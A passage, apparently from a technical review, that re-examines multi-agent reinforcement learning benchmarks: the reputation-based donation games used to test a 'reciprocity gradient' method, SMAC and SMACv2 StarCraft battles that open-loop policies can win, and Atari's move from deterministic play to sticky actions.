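where r_own is HybridCoop's reputation, r_recipient is the recipient's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. HybridCoop gives 0.99 when both reputations are 1, 0.5 when one is 1 and the other 0, and 0.01 when both are 0.

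In the experiments, HybridCoop is again paired with AllDefector, and both again rate by Simple Standing. In the intended best reply, the learner gives to HybridCoop and refuses AllDefector, which protects its own reputation as long as AllDefector's is bad. It also sends signals that keep HybridCoop's reputation high and AllDefector's low. This reply earns (9.93 − 1)/4 ≈ 2.23 in the long run.

According to Lin and colleagues, a learner needs both halves to get beyond about 70% of the reference score, but their formulas imply a much smaller penalty for lacking them. Simple Standing never counts a gift as bad, so a learner that gives in full to everyone and praises everyone has an excellent reputation. HybridCoop also has an excellent reputation. With these two constant policies, the learner earns (9.93 − 2)/4 ≈ 1.98, or 88% of the reference score.

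The action policy also may not need to be conditional. If a learner never gives but signals as intended, HybridCoop rates it badly and AllDefector rates it well, since refusing a bad recipient is justified. If reputation is the plain average of all signals, the learner's reputation settles near 0.5. HybridCoop still gives 0.92 to a recipient with that reputation, so the learner earns about 2.31, slightly more than the intended policy. If only the latest signal counted, the learner's reputation would swing between 0 and 1, it would earn about 1.87, and the conditional action policy would be clearly better. The rule for averaging signals therefore determines whether this regime tests the action policy.

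### The taxonomy

Lin and colleagues classify their regimes as follows.

| Opponents | What the learner trains | Best reply | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporters | action | give everything | degenerate |
| Honest reporters | signal | always praise | degenerate |
| L3 | action | give everything | degenerate |
| L3 or L6 | signal | "constant", matching the opponents' rule | degenerate |
| ProudCoop and AllDefector, c = 1 | signal | constant | degenerate |
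| L6 | action | depends on the recipient's reputation | discriminative |
| ProudCoop and AllDefector, c = 5 | signal | depends on the donor's gift | discriminative |
| HybridCoop and AllDefector | both | both depend on the state | discriminative |

L6 appears in both classes because the learner trains its signals in one case and its actions in the other. The fourth row is odd because the signal policies the learner found there were close to reporting the gift honestly, and a signal that depends on the gift is conditional. The label may still be roughly right about the payoffs, since donors who follow L3 or L6 nearly always give in full once reputations are good, and an honest report of a full gift is the same as praise.

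### What else belongs to the regime

Several settings besides the opponents can move a regime from one class to the other.

**Starting reputations.** Lin and colleagues start the agents' reputations at 0.5, at random values between 0 and 1, or at values typical of an established population. The choice matters most for Stern Judging because of the way they make the rule continuous. For a gift x to a recipient of reputation y, the signal is

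½ [1 + tanh(5(x − 0.5)) × tanh(5(y − 0.5))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. If y is 1, a full gift brings a signal of 0.99 and a refusal 0.01. If y is 0.6, the same choices bring 0.73 and 0.27. If y is exactly 0.5, the second factor is zero and the signal is 0.5 whatever the donor does. In a population where everyone starts at 0.5 and rates this way, no gift can ever change a reputation, so the best policy is never to give.

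An established population has the opposite problem, since it contains too few bad recipients to make discrimination worth much. Random starting values supply both good and bad recipients, and Lin and colleagues used them to obtain a conditional action policy against L6. From the other starting points, training ended in giving to everyone or got stuck.

**Population size.** In populations of five or more, where every agent except the learner plays L6, reputations cluster at the good end of the scale. Lin and colleagues report that unconditional cooperation is then near-optimal and that their learner settled on it. Reputations probably stay high because the learner's signals carry less weight in larger populations. The learner reports honestly in these experiments, so it gives an opponent a lower rating for refusing to cooperate with it, even when Stern Judging would approve of the refusal.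 It supplies half the signals about each opponent in a population of three but only one in 29 in a population of thirty, where the L6 players' ratings keep nearly everyone in good standing. The learner's steady scores from five to thirty agents are therefore no evidence that conditional behaviour scales, even though the opponents still play L6.

A larger population weakens the ProudCoop regime in a similar way. ProudCoop's generosity depends on its own reputation, which is an average over all its recipients' signals, so the learner can do little to change that reputation when the population is large.

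In most experiments the same pairs meet several times in an episode. Lin and colleagues also tried a matching rule under which each ordered pair meets exactly once, which removes direct reciprocity and leaves six interactions among three agents. HybridCoop then gives to the learner only once, and the learner rates it only after receiving the gift, so praise can no longer bring a larger gift. Signals still have some minor uses, such as making a later refusal to give to AllDefector look justified.

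Under this rule, the learner's signal policy against HybridCoop became constant in every run. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a training signal too weak to learn from, and they measured a fivefold drop in it. But the order of events suggests there was also little left to learn. They accept this explanation for ProudCoop under the same matching rule, where they describe the best reply as nearly flat. If the best reply to HybridCoop is also nearly flat, the constant signals there are not a collapse.

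**Donation cost and the share of cooperators.** These two are best taken together. Suppose a share p of the other agents give in full to a learner in good standing, the rest never give, and refusing the defectors does the learner's reputation no harm. Suppose also that a learner who never gives receives nothing. Giving only to cooperators then earns p(b − c)/2, and giving to everyone earns (pb − c)/2. The gap for a constant action policy is

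conditioning gap = ½ min(c(1 − p), p(b − c))

As with the good and bad partners in the first section, the gap is the smaller of the two constant policies' shortfalls.

| Share of cooperators (p) | Best score, c = 1 | Gap, c = 1 | Best score, c = 5 | Gap, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 3.60 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Lin and colleagues varied the share of cooperators from 20% to 80%. They describe 50% as discriminative, with the regime becoming degenerate towards 0% and 100%. Under the formula, the gap does fall to zero at both ends, but it is largest at p = c/b. That is 50% when a gift costs 5, as in their ProudCoop experiments, and only 10% when it costs 1, as in their HybridCoop experiments. When a gift costs 1, moving from 20% to 80% cooperators quadruples the best attainable score but cuts the gap to a quarter.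 A learner's payoff can therefore rise steeply with the share of cooperators while the test of its conditional behaviour gets weaker.

A high enough cost makes giving pointless even when the recipient is good. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that each of the leading eight is stable in a population that uses it to judge reputations, if the discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one, exceeds c/b. With b = 10, the discount factor must exceed 0.1 when a gift costs 1 and 0.5 when it costs 5. In the simplified game, a player whose discount factor is below c/b does best by never giving, whether the recipient is good or bad.

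The stated share of cooperators can also differ from the real one, because the number of cooperators must be a whole number. In a population of five, the settings labelled 20% and 30% both put one cooperator among the learner's four opponents, so they are the same regime.

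## The donation-game results, regime by regime

Lin and colleagues built these regimes to test their own training method, the *reciprocity gradient*. They report that it learns conditional policies where standard methods collapse to constant ones. Their results show that the method can learn conditional behaviour, but the comparison with other methods is much weaker than it looks.

### How the methods learn

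A gift costs the donor immediately. Any return comes later, by way of the recipient's signal, the donor's reputation and another agent's decision. The reciprocity gradient works out this chain with calculus. For one gift and one later meeting:

value of giving slightly more = −c + b × (change in signal per unit of gift) × (change in reputation per unit of signal) × (change in later gift per unit of reputation)

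If only the latest signal counts, all three factors are 1 against the honest reporters of the previous section. With b = 10 and c = 1, the result is 9, so the learner should give more. In a full episode, a gift affects many later meetings, some through third parties. The learner uses backpropagation to add up the effects along all these paths.

The calculation needs formulas for how the opponents give and rate. In one version of the experiments, the learner uses the opponents' true formulas. In the other, it fits small neural networks to imitate the public gifts and signals it observes from the opponents. It then replays episodes with these networks in place of the real opponents and adjusts its own policies.

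The main baselines, DPG, DDPG and TD3, have no model of the opponents. Each uses the rewards the learner actually received to train a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward from an observation and an action. The policy then shifts towards actions for which the critic predicts more reward. DDPG adds a store of past experience and slowly changing copies of the networks to steady training. TD3 adds a second critic and further safeguards. Lin and colleagues argue that sampled rewards are too noisy to show how much a gift benefits the giver through a chain of other agents.

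### The main result

In the main regime, the learner trains both its action and signal policies against HybridCoop and AllDefector. A gift costs 1, and reputations start at random values. Each training run starts with new random network weights, and the ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Payoff per interaction | Share of the 2.25 reference | Runs with both policies conditional |
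|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity gradient, true formulas | 2.24 ± 0.09 | 99% | 4 of 5 |
| Reciprocity gradient, learned models | 2.225 ± 0.028 | 99% | 20 of 20 |
| DPG | 1.81 ± 0.13 | 80% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 1.55 ± 0.11 | 69% | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 1.54 ± 0.10 | 69% | 0 of 10 |

With learned models, the reciprocity gradient used 1,000 real episodes per run (200 rounds of five), while the baselines used 625 (125 rounds of five). The difference probably doesn't matter, because TD3 still scored only 1.57 over five runs when Lin and colleagues gave it 200 rounds.

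Two other differences could matter more. The reciprocity gradient also made 10,000 policy updates on episodes simulated with the learned models, while no baseline trained on simulated episodes. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the gradient from the benefit of having a simulator, although Lin and colleagues credit the gradient. The reciprocity gradient's signal network also used a learning rate of 0.003, a hundred times the baselines' 0.00003. Lin and colleagues chose the higher rate because their analysis predicts a much weaker training signal for the signal policy than for the action policy. The baselines may also have needed a higher rate.

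### The missing comparison with the best constant policy

DPG reached 80% of the reference with two constant policies, so Lin and colleagues' limit of about 70% for learners without two conditional policies cannot be right.

The previous section put the long-run value of giving everything and praising everyone at 88% of the reference. Smaller gifts do even better, because the continuous version of Simple Standing is lenient about them. For a gift x to a recipient of reputation y, the signal is

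1 − ¼ [1 − tanh(5(x − 0.5))] × [1 + tanh(5(y − 0.5))]

Suppose the learner gives 0.55 to everyone and praises everyone. HybridCoop, whose reputation is close to 1, rates such a gift at 0.63. AllDefector, whose reputation is about 0.5, rates it at 0.80. If reputation is the plain average of all signals, the learner's reputation settles at about 0.72, and HybridCoop then gives it 0.97. With these two constant policies, the learner earns (9.72 − 1.10)/4 ≈ 2.16 per interaction, or 96% of the reference.

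A conditional learner can do better than that by giving 0.55 to HybridCoop only, praising HybridCoop and condemning AllDefector, which earns about 2.32, or 103% of the reference. The conditioning gap is therefore around 0.16, or 7% of the best score. The 19 to 30 percentage points that separate the reciprocity gradient from the baselines instead measure the distance to whichever constant policies the baselines happened to reach.

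These are long-run values. Real episodes start from random reputations and end after a limited number of meetings, so trained agents following the same policies could score somewhat lower. A search for the best constant policy would have tested this and taken little compute, since all the experiments together took about eight hours on one laptop processor, but Lin and colleagues report no such search.

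It isn't clear which constant policies the baselines learned. Lin and colleagues describe TD3's gifts in this regime as close to zero in one part of the paper and close to 1 in another. The payoffs can't show which description is right, because with constant praise both extremes earn between 1.9 and 2.0 in the long run.

The same problem affects the tests in larger populations. With ten runs per setting, the learner scored 1.90 to 2.32 in populations of five to thirty when half the opponents were nominally HybridCoop players, and 3.36 to 3.59 when 80% were. In the population of five with two HybridCoop players, it scored 2.17. An agent that gave 0.55 to everyone and praised everyone would also earn about 2.17 there, by the formulas above. The method keeps earning good payoffs as the population grows, but we can't tell from the payoffs whether it behaves conditionally.

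Lin and colleagues also ran a version of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, against one ProudCoop player and one AllDefector. The learner scored 2.47 a round, which they present as a success for conditional behaviour. But a learner that always defects and always praises would score about 5 against ProudCoop and 1 against AllDefector, an average of 3.

### Regimes where a constant policy is enough

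In Lin and colleagues' summary of scores, not every method reaches the reference in the degenerate regimes, which they use as sanity checks. This contradicts their statement that every method does.

| Opponents | What the learner trains | Reciprocity gradient | DPG, DDPG and TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporters | action | 89–95% | 20–44% |
| L3 | action | 89–95% | 33–49% |
| Honest reporters | signal | 67–85% | 53–60% |
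| L3 | signal | 84–94% | 92–93% |
| L6 | signal | 71–93% | 79–92% |
| ProudCoop and AllDefector, c = 1 | signal | 95% | 79–92% |

The reciprocity gradient falls short of the 4.5 reference in the action rows because the reference assumes that everyone gives in full from the first meeting, but a reputation takes time to build. Against honest reporters, the learner gave everything to everyone and scored 4.26 when reputation covered the whole history and 4.36 when only the latest signal counted.

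The baselines' scores in those two rows are a bigger problem, because giving everything to everyone is best or very nearly best in both, yet the baselines earned less than half the reference. An inability to condition cannot explain these low scores, so it may not explain the baselines' failures in the discriminative regimes either.

The baselines may have done poorly against L3 because the runs were too short. Their detailed scores, 33% to 36%, come from three runs of 15 rounds each, or 75 episodes per run, whereas their learning curves in the discriminative regimes took about 20 rounds to level off.

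Short runs can't be the whole explanation, though. Against L6, with reputations typical of an established population, the baselines had the full budget of ten runs of 125 rounds and still scored only 46% to 49%, compared with 87% for the reciprocity gradient. Lin and colleagues class L6 action training as discriminative, but their own learner does well from those starting reputations by giving to everyone, so the baselines missed a good constant policy.

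DDPG and TD3 did much better when the best policy was to give nothing. Against ProudCoop and AllDefector, with both policies in training, giving nothing and praising everyone earns 2.5. In three runs of only 15 rounds, DDPG scored 2.39 and TD3 2.37, slightly more than the reciprocity gradient's 2.34, while DPG scored 1.88.

The three higher scores are 104% to 106% of the 2.25 reference, so 2.25 can't be the optimum. Unconditional cooperation, which is Lin and colleagues' explanation, can't produce these scores, because a learner that gives in full to both partners earns at most (10 − 2)/4 = 2.0, or 89% of the reference. To score 2.39, DDPG must have given very little.

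The baselines learned to stop giving when it was wasteful, but mostly failed to learn to give when it was worthwhile. This is roughly what Lin and colleagues' theory of noisy sampled rewards predicts, because a gift lowers the giver's reward immediately and its benefit arrives later through other agents. The result supports their claim that these methods struggle with delayed, indirect rewards, which is different from claiming that the methods can't learn conditional policies.

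As discussed in the previous section, the "constant" label on the signal rows for L3 and L6 is questionable because the learned signals were close to honest reports. The label can't be checked without the score of a constant signal. Whether or not the label is right, these two rows show no advantage for the reciprocity gradient, because the baselines' scores are close to its own.

### One regime name, several scores

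The scores for L6 and the ProudCoop pair differ a good deal between tables. Much of the variation comes from differences in starting reputations and donation costs, which make the tables separate regimes.

| Opponents and training | Starting reputations | Reciprocity gradient | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| L6, action | random | 3.25 (true formulas, 5 runs) | – |
| L6, action | random | 2.81 ± 0.42 (learned models, 10 runs) | – |
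| L6, action | established population | 3.94 ± 0.12 (learned models) | 2.09–2.19 |
| ProudCoop pair, signal, c = 1 | all 0.5 | 2.11 ± 0.02 (true formulas, 10 runs) | – |
| ProudCoop pair, signal, c = 1 | random | 2.01 ± 0.03 (true formulas, 10 runs) | – |
| ProudCoop pair, signal, c = 5 | all 0.5 | 0.43 ± 0.07 (learned models, 5 runs) | – |
| ProudCoop pair, signal, c = 5 | random | 0.82 ± 0.40 (learned models, 5 runs) | – |
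| ProudCoop pair, signal, c = 5 | not stated | 1.20 ± 0.05 (learned models, 5 runs) | 0.66–0.76 |

For L6, the difference is due to the starting point, because giving to everyone earns a much lower payoff when random starts produce many bad recipients. The 3.94 in the baseline comparison therefore comes from the easier regime, where conditional behaviour matters least.

The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Both describe five runs of signal training at a cost of 5, with learned models of the same opponents, yet one average is 0.82 (66% of the reference) and the other is 1.20 (96%). The conclusion depends on which is right, because 1.20 is far above the baselines, while 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.40, is barely distinguishable from DPG's 0.76. Lin and colleagues plan to release their code once a venue accepts the paper, and until then nobody else can easily tell which number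 to use.

The baselines may have done about as well as a constant signal allows in this regime. Constant praise earns 0.625 at this cost, and the baselines all scored a little more. A constant signal somewhat below 1 would reduce the learner's wasted gifts to AllDefector, which could explain the difference.

### The 21-point probe

To check whether a policy is conditional, Lin and colleagues feed the trained action network 21 recipient reputations, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and take the standard deviation of the gifts it chooses. They test the signal network the same way, using 21 donor gifts. A constant policy scores 0, and a policy that reports the gift exactly scores 0.31. They treat 0.20 as the threshold for a conditional policy.

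They decline to rank methods by this number because a clean step from refusing to giving can have the same standard deviation as a meaningless fluctuation, though only the step may be a good policy. They use the probe only to separate constant policies from the rest.

Even for that purpose, the threshold is rough. An action policy that gives the full amount at every reputation except 0 scores 0.22 and passes. A policy whose gifts rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.19 and fails, although it responds to every change in reputation. The probe also weights all 21 inputs equally, including reputations that the learner rarely encounters.

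The signal probe can also miss conditional behaviour. A signal may depend on the learner's own reputation, but the probe fixes that reputation at 0.5. At that value, the continuous version of Stern Judging always signals 0.5, so a learner that had copied the rule perfectly would score 0 and look constant.

In the main HybridCoop regime, the action policy averaged 0.27 on the probe and the signal policy 0.19. Lin and colleagues count all 20 runs as conditional, but this doesn't follow from the threshold they set, because a signal average of 0.19 means that at least one run fell below it. In a repeat with seven runs, the signal average was 0.17 and they counted all seven. They seem to have judged by the shape of the curves, since they describe a step for every action policy and an S-curve for every signal policy. That is reasonable, and all the averages are far above the baselines' maximum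 of 0.05.

### When each pair meets only once

Lin and colleagues repeated the joint HybridCoop training under the matching rule that prevents direct reciprocity, with seven runs for each way of matching agents.

| | Repeated meetings | One meeting per ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2.21 ± 0.02 (98%) | 1.81 ± 0.28 (80%) |
| Action probe | 0.27 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.10 |
| Signal probe | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
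| Runs with a conditional action policy | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Runs with a conditional signal policy | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The signals may be constant because the training signal is too weak to learn from, as Lin and colleagues think, or because signals hardly matter in the regime tested. Their evidence is the size of the gradient, which determines how each network changes, in two runs for each kind of matching. It fell from 0.0135 to 0.0026 for the signal network and rose from 0.32 to 0.77 for the action network.

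A small gradient fits both explanations, since the gradient would also be small if the signal barely affected the payoff. The lower payoff does not prove a collapse either, since the best attainable score would also fall if the signal could no longer lead to a larger gift. One could separate the two explanations by fixing a conditional signal by hand and checking whether the payoff rises.

The baselines again did worse in the joint regime, at 62% to 69%. When only the action policy was trained against L6, the reciprocity gradient reached 68% and the strongest baseline 30%. Lin and colleagues report that never giving earns 56%, so every baseline scored well below this trivial constant policy. When only the signal was trained against ProudCoop and AllDefector, the reciprocity gradient and DPG both reached 78%. Lin and colleagues say that all four methods converged on that score, although TD3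 reached only 65%.

### The claims that survive

The best evidence that the reciprocity gradient learns useful conditional behaviour comes from L6 with random starting reputations. With the opponents' true formulas, the agent learned in all five runs to give to recipients with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, and the runs averaged 3.25. In a variant with learned models, three runs ended in constant policies and averaged 2.71. If 2.71 is close to the best constant score, conditioning adds about 0.5 points per interaction, a much larger gain than in the HybridCoop regime.

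Learning this policy from observation is less reliable. Lin and colleagues let the learner play 100 episodes at random so that its models would cover unusual situations, then froze the models. Seven of ten runs became conditional and averaged 3.06, while the other three became constant and averaged about 2.22. The paper's claim of recovering 94% of the score achieved with true formulas counts only the seven successful runs. All ten averaged 2.81, or 87%, barely more than the 2.71 of the constant policies.

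In the HybridCoop regime, the method reliably produced two conditional policies and earned more than the trained baselines did. But this higher payoff does not show that conditional behaviour was necessary, because a constant policy may earn almost as much.

Earlier work gives some support to the broader claim that learning from sampled rewards tends to end in constant policies. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents under the Stern Judging reputation rule with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from sampled rewards. The agents mostly learned to defect whatever their partner's reputation, and cooperation reached only about 40% even when a gift was worth ten times its cost. But all ten agents were learning at once, and always defecting is the best reply to others who always defect,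 so this is a bad equilibrium rather than a collapse in the sense used here. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, found that Q-learners could reach cooperation under some reputation rules, though some agents had to start out cooperative when the benefits were low.

A more recent result counts against the claim in its general form. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called COOPER from sampled rewards, without differentiating through models of its opponents. They placed it among nine fixed players of three kinds: two that always cooperated, two that defected unless their partner had a good reputation, and five that played a reputation-aware version of tit-for-tat. COOPER learned to assign a different reputation to each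 kind. It cooperated at a high rate with the players that responded to reputation and slightly less with the unconditional cooperators, which it could exploit.

The difference in cooperation was small, and COOPER has built-in components for tracking reputations that DPG, DDPG and TD3 lack. In a separate experiment where all agents were learning, Song and colleagues found that plain PPO, which also learns from sampled rewards but lacks these components, ended in defection. Sampled rewards can therefore produce conditional behaviour in a reputation game, at least with a suitable design. The failures of DPG, DDPG and TD3 are evidence about those methods with the settings Lin and colleagues gave them.

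## StarCraft battles that can be won without observing them

The donation game is small enough that one can calculate what a constant policy earns. In larger environments, researchers have to train a restricted policy and measure its score. The best-known case uses simulated StarCraft battles in which teams of agents learn to fight together.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, usually called SMAC, of 14 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's script controls the enemy. Each agent sees only what is within a distance of 9 of its unit and can shoot at enemies within 6. The learning algorithm may use information about the whole battlefield during training, but the agents have only their own observations when they fight. The team wins if it kills every enemy before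 time runs out, and the score is the share of battles it wins.

SMAC was designed to test cooperation between agents that each have only part of the information. Winning takes coordinated tactics such as *focus fire*, in which several units attack one enemy at a time, and *kiting*, in which units lead enemies on a chase while staying out of reach. SMAC became the field's usual test, and according to *POGEMA* (2024), a later benchmark, most papers that propose new algorithms for teams of agents report results on it.

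### Why a predictable battle needs no observations

Suppose that a battle always starts in the same state, and that the same actions in the same state always have the same result. Some fixed sequence of actions is then optimal:

1. The full list of what every agent does at every step determines how the battle goes, and therefore whether the team wins.
2. A team that watches the battle also produces one such list each time it plays. If its choices involve chance, it may produce different lists in different battles, and its win rate is the average result of those lists.
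3. An average can't exceed the best result in it, so at least one list does as well as the team that produced it.
4. An agent that knows the time step and which unit it controls can play its own part of that list without seeing anything else.

The restricted class here is the open-loop policies, which see only the time step and the agent's identity. *Closed-loop* policies also see the battle. In a fully deterministic battle, the conditioning gap between the two classes is zero, because if a closed-loop team wins even once, an open-loop team can replay its actions and win every time.

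### Training agents to fight blind

SMAC comes close to meeting these conditions, because each map always has the same units in the same starting positions. In *SMACv2* (2022, revised 2023), Ellis, Cook and colleagues tested how much worse agents perform when they cannot observe the battle. They used two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams, and QMIX estimates the value of the team's joint action by combining a separate estimate for each agent. The closed-loop agents received the usual observations plus the time step, while the open-loop agents received only the time step and their identity. The researchers trained open-loop QMIX only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

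| Open-loop result | Map | Agents' army | Enemy army |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO as good as closed-loop | 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same |
| | 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same |
| | 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same |
| | bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same |
| High win rate, but well below closed-loop | 8m_vs_9m | 8 Marines | 9 Marines |
| | 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines |
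| MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings |
| Neither learned a good policy | 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines |
| | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots |
| | 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots |
| | corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings |

Open-loop agents did significantly worse overall, but they failed completely on only four maps. On the four maps at the top of the table, where the armies are equal, a closed-loop agent's win rate is no evidence that it responds to the battle.

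The open-loop agents still received some information about the battle. SMAC gives every agent a list of the actions it can currently take, and an attack on a particular enemy appears there only when that enemy is in range. Ellis and colleagues left this list in place. An agent that prefers attacking to moving will therefore advance until an enemy is in range and then shoot, even though it receives no observations. The win rates may therefore overstate what a truly fixed sequence of actions can achieve.

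An open-loop agent's failure on a map does not prove that winning requires observations, because the agent may have missed a winning sequence of actions. On 2c_vs_64zg, MAPPO found no good open-loop policy, although QMIX's success shows that one existed. The same may be true of the four maps at the bottom of the table. One could check by recording the actions from a closed-loop team's wins on those maps and replaying them. If the replays won as often as the original team, the maps would be degenerate.

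### Predicting values from the clock

Ellis and colleagues also measured how much the observations affect a trained team's estimate of how well it will do. They recorded about 12,000 battles by each trained QMIX team and set chosen features of the recordings to zero, which is called *masking*. They then trained a new network to predict the original team's value estimates from the remaining features.

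With every feature masked, the network had little information besides the time step, yet its typical error peaked at about 15% of the average value and was 5 to 10% for most of an episode. The error was largest on the map 5m_vs_6m, where it averaged 21%, but it was 14% there even with nothing masked.

These results are weaker evidence than the open-loop win rates, because a team's prospects can be predictable even when its best action is not. A chess champion playing a beginner is almost certain to win at every stage of the game, but still has to see the beginner's moves. Similarly, the average error with everything masked was 7.8% on corridor and 7.2% on 2c_vs_64zg, yet open-loop training failed on corridor and succeeded on 2c_vs_64zg.

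### Random teams and starting positions

Ellis and colleagues then designed a replacement, SMACv2, in which every battle is different. The game draws each unit at random from three types, two with a probability of 45% each and a special one with 10%. In some battles the two armies start at random positions that mirror each other, and in others the enemies surround the agents. SMACv2 also replaces the uniform sight and attack ranges with ones that depend on the unit type. *AIR* (2024), which uses both benchmarks, adds that agents in SMACv2 see only a sector of the circle around them.

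The researchers repeated the open-loop test with MAPPO, and the open-loop agents learned no good policy on any map, including those where ordinary MAPPO and QMIX won often. Their failure is more convincing because they still had the list of available actions. The evidence comes from the maps with equal armies, though, because every algorithm had a very low win rate when 20 agents faced 23 enemies, so the open-loop agents' failure there shows little.

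Hiding every feature also raised the prediction error more in SMACv2, by 12 to 18 percentage points on the five-unit maps, compared with at most about 7 points on the SMAC maps. Some of this difference may arise because random armies make some battles harder than others, which makes values harder to predict whether or not the best actions change.

When Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions, MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100%. Less varied armies also made the battles easier, while the new ranges made little difference. But these experiments measure difficulty for closed-loop agents, and a battle can become harder without making observations more useful. The experiments therefore don't show which of the changes stopped open-loop agents from winning.

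### When randomness makes observation useful

Randomness creates a conditioning gap only if it changes which action is best. Suppose a team faces two enemies and wins 90% of battles if it attacks the weaker one first, but 50% if it attacks the stronger one first. If the weaker enemy is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a fixed plan wins 70% of battles, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If the weaker enemy is on the left 95% of the time, always attacking the left enemy first wins 88% and the gap shrinks to 2 points. If the weaker enemy is always on the left and only the enemies' total strength varies, results still differ from battle to battle, but the gap is zero.

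Atari games had the same problem earlier. Their standard test environment was fully deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates this with the Brute, an algorithm that stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried and mostly follows the best one so far. In an earlier test, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

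The remedy was *sticky actions*. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. After an unexpected repeat, the game is no longer in the state that the next memorised move was meant for, so the agent has to look at the screen to recover. The table compares average scores for the Brute and for DQN, a standard learning algorithm.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
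|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed while DQN's barely changed. The Freeway row also shows that a failed search doesn't rule out a high-scoring fixed sequence. In the deterministic version, replaying the moves from one of DQN's games would have matched DQN's score of about 32 points, but the Brute never found such a sequence and averaged 1.1.

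A popular alternative to sticky actions was to begin each game with a random number of idle moves. This has no effect in Freeway. In other games it stops a single fixed sequence of actions from working, but methods like the Brute still do well because the game is deterministic after the start, so they can store a separate sequence for each starting state. Sticky actions became the default in *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, but *First return, then explore* (2020) found that many papers were still using idle moves.

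SMACv2 also randomises only the start of each battle. There are too many possible starts for an agent to memorise a sequence for each, so agents must learn something more general. But if the rest of the battle is close to deterministic, a team that knew every unit's type and position at the start, and saw nothing afterwards, could in principle do about as well as a team that watched throughout. The open-loop check doesn't test such policies, because its agents never see the start. SMACv2 therefore clearly tests whether agents take the starting situation into account, but it may not test whether they react to events during the battle.

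Noise in the agents' observations doesn't change what their actions do, so in a deterministic battle it makes observing less useful but leaves the best fixed sequence of actions exactly as good as before. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduced another variant, MessySMAC, which has noisy observations and more varied starting states. Of these changes, only the varied starting states can make an open-loop policy worse.

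### SMAC after the repair

Researchers still use the original SMAC, usually alongside a newer version. *STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026) reports the best results to date on both SMAC and SMACv2 for agents that learn several tasks from recorded battles. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) also uses both. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) cites the near-optimal scores on SMAC as a reason to prefer SMACv2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that methods can overfit to SMAC's fixed maps.

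*MARPO* (2025) combines the original SMAC with SMAC-Hard, where the enemy switches randomly between scripts, much like mixing opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes observation valuable if the scripts require different responses, which could be tested by running an open-loop baseline.

SMACv2 seems to test the use of visible information better than it tests coping with hidden information. *AgentMixer* (2024) found that ordinary MAPPO agents did about as well on SMACv2 as agents that could see the whole battlefield. If seeing everything helps so little, agents have little reason to work out what their teammates can see.

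Ellis and colleagues had anticipated this problem and added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. Agents did much worse there than when every agent within range could see the enemy. The difference was clear only after the researchers removed the list of available actions, probably because the list revealed which enemies were in range. But a lower score doesn't prove that a better algorithm could recover the missing information, because even the best possible team might do badly with no direct way to communicate.

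Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for hidden information by estimating how much one agent's observations help predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own observations reveal. The measure was positive on six of nine SMAC maps and two of three SMACv2-style maps, so they suggest that the redesign may not have made private information more important.

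That conclusion is doubtful, partly because three maps are too few. Each agent also acts only on its own observations during a battle. Once those are known, a teammate's observations can't help predict its actions, so the true value should be zero on every map. The positive readings probably come from approximations in the estimate. The same measure detected nothing in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must exchange clues.

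Other multi-agent benchmarks have clearer shortcuts. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained agents that received no observations, not even the time step. These blind agents earned substantial rewards on some tasks in MaBrax, where several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body. This fits the earlier finding that preset rhythms can make a robot walk, though a substantial reward can still be lower than the best policy's.

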